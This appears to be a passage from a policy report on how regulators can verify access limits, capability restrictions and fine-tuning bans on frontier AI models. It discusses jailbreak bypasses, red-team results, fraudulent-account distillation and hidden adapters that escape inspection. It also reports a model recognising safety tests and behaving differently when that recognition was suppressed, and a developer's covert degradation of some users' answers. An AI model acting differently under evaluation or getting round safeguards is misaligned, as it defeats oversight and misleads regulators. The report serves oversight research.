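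Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* comes close to this position in criticising laws such as SB 53. Amodei had argued for transparency first, so that lawmakers could use the evidence to write stricter rules later. Transformer accepts that early rules can turn into "safety theater", but calls the gradual approach "dangerously naive" if powerful AI is only a year or two away, as Amodei expects. The article is more about the risk of losing control of AI than about limits on customers, but its reasoning applies to both, because evidence that arrives after the harm is of little use.

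A simple calculation shows when an unconfirmed condition is as bad as none. Let B be the benefit of releasing the model, H₁ the expected harm if the company keeps the condition, H₂ the expected harm if it doesn't, and k the chance that it does. Release is worthwhile on average if

B > k × H₁ + (1 − k) × H₂

Suppose, in the same units, that the benefit of release (B) is 100, the harm if the company complies (H₁) is 20, and the harm if it doesn't (H₂) is 300. If the regulator is 90% confident that the company will comply, the expected harm is 48 and release is worthwhile. If it assumes the company won't comply, the expected harm is 300 and it should refuse. The decision changes when the probability of compliance (k) is about 71%. Treating conditional approval as full approval assumes k is zero, which is too pessimistic if the company faces large penalties and its staff can report it safely.

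The regulator can also correct some mistakes. If it finds that a company has broken a condition on a closed model, it can order the company to switch the model off, which limits H₂. It can't do this once the weights are public, so the argument for deciding beforehand is much stronger for open models.

Evidence could settle much of this dispute. Researchers can measure how soon open models catch up and how quickly software makers deliver fixes, and past breaches would help estimate k. But two regulators could agree on every number and still decide differently. At 90% confidence, one might approve the model because the average result is good. The other might refuse because a one-in-ten chance of the worse outcome is too high when the harm could include thousands of deaths.

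## Whether limits on users and staged rollouts can be checked

Most conditions that US officials set on AI models in 2026 limited who could use the models. To confirm such a limit, a checker must find out who is using the model, or at least how many people are. A condition such as "Only vetted security teams may use this" contains four separate claims, and different companies hold the evidence for each.

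| Claim | Evidence | Who holds it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation is on the list | The list, business registration, approval records | Regulator, developer, verification firm | A front company, an outdated list, a change of owner |
| The account belongs to the organisation | Company email domain, sign-on records, linked cloud accounts | Developer, cloud reseller | A stolen key, an old account that nobody closed |
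| The person at the keyboard works there | Staff and login records | Mostly the customer | A shared login, a contractor, foreign staff whom the rules exclude, a software agent working for someone else |
| Nobody passes the output on | Contracts, request logs | Mostly the customer | Resale, a proxy that forwards outsiders' requests, a copied file |

A checker's confidence in the whole condition depends mostly on the claims it is least sure of. Suppose the checker is 99% sure about the organisation, 99% sure about the account, 90% sure about the person and 70% sure about the output. If the errors are independent, there is a 62% chance that all four claims are true. Perfect checks on the organisation and the account would raise that to only 63%.

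### What the trusted-access programmes verify

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners its first restricted hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, under Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a larger scheme with three tiers, which Glasswing members have since begun moving into. Defense Access is open to individuals and has no default limit on users. Red Team Access allows an organisation up to 75 users, and Specialized Access, for teams that test systems such as power grids, allows up to 25.

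Anthropic checks organisations fairly thoroughly. An applicant gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying may have to show photo ID and take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access also needs evidence such as an industry accreditation. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, like a public registry, and usually doesn't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for Specialized Access.

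It also has good evidence of who controls an account, because the customer's administrator has to run a command that proves control of a cloud account to link it. But a customer can link up to ten Amazon accounts or Google projects, and can add one after approval without a new application, so a checker can't assume that each approval covers only one account.

The evidence about individual employees is weaker. After approval, the customer's administrator decides who gets access. For the two higher tiers, Anthropic requires these users to belong to the team named in the application. Anthropic also counts them, and a customer on its developer platform that exceeds the limit loses access in every workspace until it removes someone. But the customer itself declares that it has done background checks, and on Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation.

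OpenAI first launched its Daybreak programme as Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the programme's expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals must show government ID and sign in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the ID check links the account to a real person, while the key protects later logins. The key stops a thief who has only the password, but the account owner can still lend the key to a colleague.

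According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*, organisations can instead declare that their own sign-on system resists phishing. OpenAI may therefore have weaker evidence of who is using an organisation's account than of who is using an individual's, even though only organisations can normally get its most permissive models.

Software agents make it even harder to check who is using a model. An approved employee can start an agent and leave it to send thousands of requests, some of them on behalf of people who were never approved. Anthropic is replacing long-lived API keys with short-lived credentials that a program gets by proving its identity. A copied credential soon stops working, but the system identifies only the program, not the person who gave it the task.

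### How often the companies check again

The programmes' public guides set no regular interval for repeating identity checks. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide requires individuals to verify their identity again if they lose access because of their security settings. Its contract for the programme requires business customers to report material changes to the answers in their application. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* moved Glasswing members into Specialized Access without requiring new approval for current models. A customer that changed owners or took on a different kind of work could therefore keep its access until somebody reported the change or the developer noticed it.

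The checks can also go wrong. In 2026, OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and invited their owners to reapply. In a forum thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user dated the loss to 19 August. OpenAI apologised but did not explain the fault or say how many accounts it affected. A regulator would need both facts to judge how serious the fault was, because admitting unqualified people is much worse than losing paperwork.

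Some of the evidence is also outside the developer's systems. Persona, the firm that verifies users' identities for Anthropic, holds the ID photographs and selfies. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company can view these records on Persona's platform when it needs to but doesn't copy the images. An inspector who wanted to recheck a sample of users would have to do so through Persona.

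### Output that leaves the customer

The claim that nobody passes the output on is the hardest to confirm, because text is easy to copy and the developer can't see what happens to it. OpenAI mostly relies on its contract, which bans unauthorised resale and requires customers to report suspected misuse immediately. If customers break these terms, the usual limits on their liability don't apply. This gives them a good reason to comply, but leaves little evidence for a checker to examine.

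Anthropic deliberately lets some output from its restricted models reach people who don't have direct access to them. A security firm can apply to use the models on its customers' behalf, provided that its own staff review the results and the customers never prompt the model. In August 2026, Anthropic went further. It made Mythos 5 available inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, and announced work with partners to build the model into their tools (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Users of these products receive a patch or an alert but can't ask the model to produce an attack.

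Anthropic argues that this is much less risky than direct access, which seems right so long as users can't steer the model through the product. But it makes the condition "only listed organisations may use Mythos 5" ambiguous, since an unlisted company can now receive the model's output. A regulator would have to specify whether "use" means prompting the model or benefiting from its output. An inspector could check the first by examining which accounts can send prompts, but would also need every partner's customer list to check the second.

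### What the cloud companies see

According to Anthropic, partners could use Mythos Preview from the start through its own API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says that Amazon admitted only organisations on an initial allow-list. Gerstenhaber (2026), a Google Cloud vice-president, announced a private preview for selected customers. Even if each platform enforces its own list properly, a customer removed from one may still have access through another if the lists differ, for instance because one company removed the customer a week later than the others.

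OpenAI acknowledges that when customers use its models through other companies' platforms, it may see less directly who is using them and why. The cloud company knows who pays for the account and can measure its traffic, while the developer knows whom it approved and why. A checker needs both sets of records and can match them by account number. Anthropic asks applicants for the 12-digit number of each Amazon account they link, so matching should be easy once both companies cooperate.

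The amount of evidence also depends on the platform. On one of Google's services, a customer in Anthropic's programme must turn on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location. Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme normally requires, so for now Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers that already have an exemption from its data retention rules. Those customers may leave no stored requests, so an inspector could confirm that their accounts were approved but not what they did with the model.

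### Fraudulent accounts and large-scale copying

The best evidence on how limits on users fail comes from distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so Chinese companies breach its limits if they train their models on Claude's answers. In effect, Anthropic set itself a condition on who could use its model, and it had strong commercial reasons to enforce it.

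Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese companies had broken this limit, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

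Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. A single request often looked harmless, and the pattern became clear only across hundreds of accounts. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

A random sample of accounts would have been a poor way to find the fraudulent ones. If Anthropic had 100 million accounts, a sample of 10,000 would include two or three fraudulent accounts, and the checker might not recognise them. Searching the complete records for groups of related accounts worked much better, but only the company could do that.

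In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's report (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). According to the agencies, the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also reported that Moonshot had taken significant data from Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. Because the companies had spread their requests across developers, cloud platforms and resellers, the agencies recommended that American firms compare what they see.

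China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. A spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The newspaper added that the agencies had given no evidence. In the article's account, the ministry defended the technique but didn't address whether the companies used accounts they weren't entitled to, which is what matters for a limit on users.

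Neither American account is neutral. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on China. The agencies' advisory also appears to contain at least one error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was released until August 2025 or later. Still, Anthropic was reporting a failure of its own controls, which it had less reason to exaggerate. Its figures are probably too low, because they cover only the accounts it found.

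The evidence counts less against small, vetted tiers, because most of the accounts were presumably ordinary ones, which almost anyone can open, and a fraudulent user would stand out more among 25 named people. However, Anthropic listed security research programmes among the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It has since strengthened verification for those programmes. Hacking could also be harder for the developer to notice than copying a model, because copying takes a huge number of requests, while a hacker with a borrowed key might need only a few dozen to build one working attack.

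### Counting a staged rollout

A staged rollout is easier to check if the condition limits how many accounts have access and not who owns them. Suppose the first stage allows 1% of accounts to use a new model. The regulator recruits a random panel of 10,000 account holders and asks each to send the model a request. If the developer is using its full allowance, the expected number with access is

10,000 × 0.01 = 100

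and the standard deviation, the typical variation due to chance, is

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

The regulator might investigate if more than 120 members have access, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. If the true rate were 2%, about 200 members would have access, give or take 14, so the regulator would almost certainly notice. If it were 1.3%, the regulator would notice about 80% of the time.

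Panel members should send a real request instead of looking for the model in a menu. OpenAI warns customers that a model may be available even if it is missing from the list OpenAI's API returns. The panel also has to be random, because volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, who are more likely to have signed up for early access and could make a compliant rollout look too large.

Developers often give access to whole organisations at once, which makes the count less precise. If the 10,000 members come from 1,000 organisations with ten members each, about ten organisations will have access, give or take three. The expected number of members with access is still 100, but the standard deviation is now about 31. In the original panel, a count of 150 would be strong evidence of a breach, but in this one it could easily be due to chance.

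Even a perfect panel would almost certainly miss a handful of large customers. If five undisclosed companies had access on a service with 100 million accounts, the chance that the panel included any of them would be about one in 2,000. Yet those five could send a large share of all requests, because one company's account can serve tens of thousands of employees.

Billing and server records can fill this gap. An inspector can sort the model's customers by how much they spend and check the largest 100 individually, and the panel can cover everyone else. For partners that pay nothing, the inspector can use the server records. Suppose 1 million accounts have access and panel members with access use an average of 20,000 tokens a day. The servers should then produce about 20 billion tokens a day. If they produce 30 billion, five hidden customers using 2 billion each could explain the difference,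 but so could heavy testing by the developer's own staff.

### When a stage starts

The start of a stage can be hard to establish. A developer's staff normally use a model for weeks before release, outside testers may have it too, and the company may try a new version on some customers without announcing it. Partners used GPT-5.6 in a preview before its public release. A developer could describe any of this use as testing and start counting accounts later.

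Different platforms can also reach the same stage on different days. Fable 5 returned first to Anthropic's own products, on 1 July, and Anthropic promised only to restore it on the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Security teams approved for Mythos wait about five more business days to get it from a cloud company. Announced dates can also change. OpenAI's published deadline for individuals in its programme to start using security keys moved from 1 June to 1 September, and then to 1 October.

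The regulator can avoid most of these disputes with careful wording. For example, it could count an account from its first successful request to any version of the model, on any platform, paid or free, and have the developer report staff use separately. The regulator should also define the total used to calculate a percentage limit. If a service has 500 million registered accounts but only 100 million are active, a limit of 1% of registered accounts allows 5 million accounts, which is equal to 5% of the active ones.

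### What the evidence means for each view

The case for inspection is strongest for checking lists of approved organisations and finding large hidden customers, because the companies hold the approvals, bills and complete traffic records. Anthropic's investigation is a good example, although an inspector would also have needed the cloud companies' records. An inspector at the developer still wouldn't know who was using a customer's account.

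Outside testers can cheaply measure the size of a broad rollout without relying on the developer's figures. They can also test whether the service refuses people it should refuse, but they would still miss access given through private arrangements.

Cryptography can help more with checking how many accounts have access than with checking who holds them. A developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to its list of accounts with access, along with the total. Panel members with access could then check that their own accounts were on the list. If the developer had left out many accounts to stay under the cap, some panel members would probably find theirs missing. But cryptography would not have exposed the fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's report, because their credentials were valid.

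Sceptics can fairly cite the 24,000 accounts as evidence that some people will evade a limit covering millions of users, even when the company wants to enforce it. OpenAI states in *Request Daybreak Access* that its vetting measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The sceptics' case is weaker for a tier of 100 organisations, where a regulator could realistically check every account and interview some of the users.

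### A trial with planted accounts

The main thing missing is a measurement of how often a developer admits applicants it should refuse. A regulator could get one by applying to a restricted tier as 60 invented applicants that don't qualify, such as front companies or firms with false references. If the developer refused all 60, the regulator could be 95% confident that the developer admits fewer than 5% of such applicants. If the developer admitted six, the best estimate would be 10%, with a plausible range of about 4% to 20%.

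The regulator could test the detection of borrowed access in a similar way. Suppose 50 approved customers each lend an account to a tester, without the developer's monitoring team knowing about the trial. If the team notices 15 of them within a month, the detection rate is 30%, with a range of roughly 18% to 45%. If the team also found 12 real cases of borrowing that month, the regulator could estimate that there were about 40 in total. The true number might be higher, because real rule-breakers have more reason to hide what they are doing.

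The testers would need a clear sign of whether they had gained access. OpenAI asks newly approved customers to send a test request to confirm that their access works, but it warns that a refusal doesn't prove access is missing, since other safeguards may have blocked the request. The trial would work better on a model that only approved customers can use, such as GPT-6 Cyber, because an unapproved account should get an error even if it asks a harmless question.

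If the developer refused nearly all the false applicants and quickly noticed most of the lent accounts, that would be strong evidence that limits on small tiers can be checked. If it refused the applicants but missed the lent accounts, the regulator would have good evidence about which organisations had access, but not about which people did. The regulator could then extend inspections to the customers, or approve the model only if it would be acceptable even with some account lending.

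## Whether capability restrictions and withheld fine-tuning can be checked

A tester with one ordinary account can check part of a capability restriction, for example by asking Claude Fable 5 to write a cyberattack and seeing whether it complies. Confirming that no other request would produce the attack is much harder, because the tester would have to rule out every possible request.

### Three ways to restrict a model

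A developer can remove an ability from the weights, train the model to refuse, or put classifiers around it.

A developer can try to remove an ability by leaving the relevant material out of the training data or by training the finished model to lose it. A checker can test whether this worked by trying to restore the ability through further training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran this test in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on models with 6.9 billion parameters, after filtering texts related to biological threats out of the models' training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on such texts, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Hacking ability would probably be harder to remove, because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

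Training a model to refuse a task does not remove its ability to do the task. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, with the refusals trained away, to find out what the models can do. Classifiers that filter a model's inputs or outputs also leave the ability in its weights, and staff can change the classifiers without changing the model.

| Method | What would confirm it | How long it lasts |
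|---|---|---|
| Removal from the weights | Testers with a copy of the weights fail to restore the ability on a large budget | As long as those weights serve, unless users supply the missing knowledge |
| Trained refusal | The model refuses secret and disguised requests, and refuses similar requests in real use | Until someone retrains the model or finds a way around the refusal |
| Safety classifiers | The approved classifiers are running and block a secret set of requests | Until staff change a setting or someone finds a way around them |

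### What Fable 5's classifiers withhold

Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers because it has the same weights as the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic trains the hacking classifiers to sort requests into four categories. It wants them to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk ones, such as building exploits, even though security professionals have legitimate reasons to build exploits. Benign work, such as debugging, should pass. The classifiers also block much of the fourth category, low-risk work such as scanning public systems, to reduce the chance that a harmful request gets through.

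The margin makes the model less useful to ordinary users. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of trials and fell back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 for the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5.

A blocked request can go to another model, so the restriction withholds only the difference in capability between the two models. That difference depends heavily on the task. In tests without safeguards, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of known vulnerabilities from a description, and Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1%. But Mythos 5 built a working exploit for a version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 88.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%.

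A checker should therefore use exploit tasks. On 20 such tasks, an unrestricted model would succeed about 18 times and the fallback model about twice, or less often with its own safeguards on. That difference is large enough to show whether the restriction is working for that account against someone who doesn't try to get around it.

### The disputed bypass

The Amazon researchers whose report led to the June ban got around the restriction. In one case, Fable 5 identified a vulnerability and wrote code that showed how to exploit it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the incident's severity as contested.

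After reviewing the evidence, Anthropic argued that the technique had elicited only outputs within the safety margin. All eight other models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but it showed that the classifiers could miss something Anthropic had meant them to block.

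According to Anthropic, when its new classifier fails to block the reported technique, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. If those answers were useful, someone who tried 100 times against a 99% block rate would have a 63% chance of getting at least one, assuming the attempts were independent and Anthropic didn't close the account.

Anthropic reported that CAISI judged both the old and new safeguards to be very strong. Amazon had already bypassed the old ones. CAISI's verdict may well be fair, since strong safeguards can have gaps, but a regulator could not have learned from it whether this gap existed.

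### Why known attempts say little about unknown ones

Before the release, several groups attacked Fable 5's hacking safeguards, with very different results.

| Tester | Method or effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed partner | 30 publicly known bypasses | The model complied with none of the harmful single requests |
| Paid competitors in a private contest | 2,000 submissions | No successful bypass |
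| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per attempt | Completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks |
| AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Got answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer attacks, but could not reliably complete them |

The partner's result and AISI's are compatible because a block rate is an average over the attempts in the test. Suppose the classifier blocks 99.9% of each of nine known kinds of attempt, but never blocks a tenth kind that nobody has thought of. A test built from the first nine will give a block rate of 99.9%, but an attacker who discovers the tenth and uses it every time will never be blocked.

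The sampling formula for rare breaches does not solve this. After 2,000 failed submissions, it gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.15% of similar submissions would succeed. But real attackers might automate their attacks through the API and rewind a conversation after a block, which the competitors could not do.

Tests of Opus 4.8 show how much results can depend on the attacker's effort. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that the model's safeguards cut its success rate at reproducing known vulnerabilities from nearly 80% to 1%. But Anthropic's automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of the short hacking tasks with its default safeguards on. The two figures are not directly comparable because the tasks were different, but a regulator who saw only the first would have been far too confident in the safeguards.

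New attack methods can also make old results obsolete. CNAS notes that by January 2026, 198,000 attempts to break Anthropic's defences had produced no universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. AISI developed a stronger attack method in February, and in April it found a universal bypass of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

### Grading a bypass

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to bypasses. If a condition treated every bypass as a breach, nearly every developer would break it. A regulator therefore needs a way to tell serious bypasses from trivial ones.

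In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a bypass on four measures and add the scores to get its level:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
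- how easily an attacker could find out about it

If the first score is zero, the assessor stops and rates the bypass as informational. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the resulting level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the bypass. The assessor can't lower it.

Under the first measure, a rating depends on when it is made. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same behaviour today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Similarly, the Amazon bypass would apparently rate as informational if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The developer should not be the only one to make that comparison, because it has an interest in a low score.

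CNAS proposed a different set of four measures: how widely a bypass works, how long a task it can sustain, how dangerous the results are and how many people could use it. It wanted CAISI and the NSA to run the assessments. The industry has since moved towards a shared system. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies, had proposed ratings similar to those security teams use for software flaws.

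### Writing the restriction as a standard

"The model must not help with hacking" is a condition that nobody can confirm. A regulator could replace it with requirements that a tester can measure:

- The service blocks at least 99% of 1,000 secret harmful requests in each restricted field, including disguised ones.
- It answers at least 95% of 1,000 harmless requests on similar subjects.
- The developer stops any bypass rated high or critical within 72 hours of a report that others can reproduce, or switches off the affected feature.

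The first requirement would separate good classifiers from mediocre ones fairly reliably. A service that truly blocks 99.5% of such requests would pass about 99% of the time, and one that blocks 98% would pass about 1% of the time. The regulator would have to specify that an answer from a fallback model counts as a block. It would also have to replace the questions regularly, since the developer could find them in its logs and train the classifier on them.

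Without the second requirement, a developer could pass by making its model refuse everything. A public index already combines the two requirements. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced it on 1 December to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It also tests whether refusals hold up under common methods of attack.

The time limit matters most for unknown bypasses, because the regulator can enforce it without predicting what they will be. Anthropic has promised to "immediately begin" preliminary measures against the most severe class, but that promise sets no date for finishing. Some repairs take longer than others. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a bypass, found by government testers, that led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of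 patching them. In such a case, the developer could meet the deadline by temporarily blocking more requests.

A regulator could also require that a model's safeguards cost at least a set amount to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compared four models this way in July. The testers broke the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Cost is a useful measure because it takes determined attackers into account, but a better team might have broken the other two models' safeguards on the same budget.

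The tests would have to continue after approval, because developers change classifiers without renaming the model. In August, Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. It reported that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. A regulator could have run the same secret questions before and after the update to check that claim without seeing the classifier.

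### A restriction that users could not see

At its release, Fable 5 also had the restriction on rival AI development, which took effect without users being notified. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card's original description. When the system detected work on frontier models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, it could make the answer less useful by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or applying a small set of extra weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

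Anthropic had disclosed the restriction, but only in one paragraph of a 319-page document. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that criticism began within hours, both from the company's opponents and from researchers who normally side with it. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained why it hid the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and interrupt fewer legitimate users, but it is also harder for an outside tester to find.

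By the 3/p rule, a checker would need a random sample of about 10,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including one that the restriction affected. The checker would also have to recognise the weakened answer, and if they could do so only one time in 20, they would need about 200,000 requests. An outside tester who never asked about training frontier models would probably find nothing, however many questions they sent.

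Testing would be much easier for someone who knew which kind of task the restriction affected. Suppose it cut the model's success on those tasks from 80% to 60%. Running about 80 tasks on the public service and 80 on an unrestricted copy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester would need both the copy and the information about which tasks to try, and in this case that information came from Anthropic's own system card.

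Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a company could use the same methods to change answers for one political group, or even one person, without disclosing it. Forethought suggests that companies pledge not to use hidden interventions, and that they describe the behaviour of the whole served system as well as the model. A pledge would not make such changes easier to see from outside, but it would give an employee who knew of a hidden change a clear breach to report.

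### Models that recognise tests

A model may notice a test even if the company doesn't. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges and 50% for guessing.

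In 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often recognised when it was being tested. In one simulated hospital task, the model saw a prescription for ten times the normal dose, called the situation "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour would be. It recognised tests based on real coding sessions least often. Anthropic measured recognition by analysing the model's internal activations in two ways and by asking the model afterwards. The three measures agreed only weakly, so the exact rates are uncertain.

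A model's recognition that it is being tested matters if it changes what the model does. Anthropic ran 200 test scenarios while suppressing internal patterns associated with being tested. Suppressing one of these patterns made the model mention tests less often and cooperate more with misuse, though it still almost never helped with weapons. This is fairly weak evidence that recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, because suppressing some unrelated patterns increased misbehaviour by a similar amount.

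A model that thinks it is being tested can look either safer or more dangerous than it is in real use. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5, for example, went ahead with a dangerous biology task partly because it judged that it was being evaluated.

A model may refuse more often when it suspects it is being tested. This is mainly a problem for restrictions that rely on trained refusal, since a classifier only has to label the text in front of it. An inspector could check for it by comparing how often the model refuses test requests with how often it refuses similar requests in the logs. If the model refused 990 of 1,000 test requests but only 960 of 1,000 comparable real ones, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The problem may be smaller for the most blatant requests. A request for weapons-grade nuclear material looks like a test even when it comes from a real user,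 so the model may be just as suspicious in real use.

### Fine-tuning for one customer

A regulator might forbid fine-tuning because it can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Their result remains a serious concern for open models, but it is harder to apply to today's closed models, which often have separate classifiers.

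A failed attempt to start a fine-tuning job shows that the developer doesn't offer fine-tuning to the public. It doesn't rule out private contracts under which the developer's own engineers fine-tune a model for a customer such as a bank or a defence contractor.

Comparing the main weights with the approved ones might not reveal that model either. Developers often fine-tune by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights alone. For each table of weights W, the served model uses

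W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much smaller tables. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the adapter has only 320,000 numbers, or 0.32% as many. The file containing W still has the approved hash, and the service can apply the adapter to one customer's requests only. Anthropic's hidden safeguard listed a method of this kind among its options.

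A regulator could require a register of every set of weights and every adapter, recording the model each came from, who trained it, the training data, the accounts with access to it and its results on the secret test set. An inspector could compare the register with the files on the serving machines and with records of training jobs. If the company had run 400 jobs in a month and the register accounted for 397, the inspector would ask about the other three.

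The register would also settle what happens to older fine-tuned models, because each would have an entry and an end date. If staff had labelled a customer's model as internal research, the inspector would discover this only by also checking who was using it.

The regulator would have to decide what counts as fine-tuning. Some models accept prompts of up to a million tokens, enough for several books of instructions and examples. A service can also store notes from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts. Neither method changes the weights, but both can make the model behave as if someone had trained it for that customer. Adjusting the model's internal activations is even closer to training, though it does not change the weights either.

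One workable rule would ban changing weights, adapters or activations for a particular customer, but allow long prompts and stored memory as long as they pass through the standard classifiers. The regulator could also require approval for any customer's setup that blocks measurably fewer of the secret requests than the standard service does, however the developer built it.

### Where the four views part

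Hidden restrictions and private fine-tuning are the best evidence for inspection, because both leave traces in a company's settings, files and training records, where an outsider would find them only by luck. Supporters of outside testing can reply that checking the settings would not have revealed the Amazon bypass, since the classifiers were running and missed it. Cryptographic or hardware proof would not have revealed the bypass either, although such proof could rule out an extra adapter on the machines it covers. Sceptics are right that nobody can confirm that a model will always obey an absolute ban. Their case is weaker against a required block rate and a deadline for repairs, because a regulator can check whether a company has met them.

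The main disagreement is about whether a good score on a secret test set predicts how well a model will withstand new attacks. Researchers could test this by taking 20 versions of different companies' safeguards, recording each one's block rate on the test set, and giving fresh teams the same budget to attack each version. If the versions with higher block rates also lasted longer before a serious bypass, regulators could rely on the test set between the more expensive team attacks. With 20 versions, a correlation above about 0.45 would be unlikely to arise by chance. If there were no such relationship, a regulator would have to put most of its effort into finding bypasses and enforcing the repair deadline.

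A regulator could test whether inspectors can detect secret fine-tuning by having a developer train adapters for ten cooperating customers and leave them off the register. If inspectors found nine or ten of the adapters from the training and serving records, the regulator could realistically enforce a ban on private fine-tuning. If they found only two or three, the regulator should assume that some customers could have such models without its knowledge.
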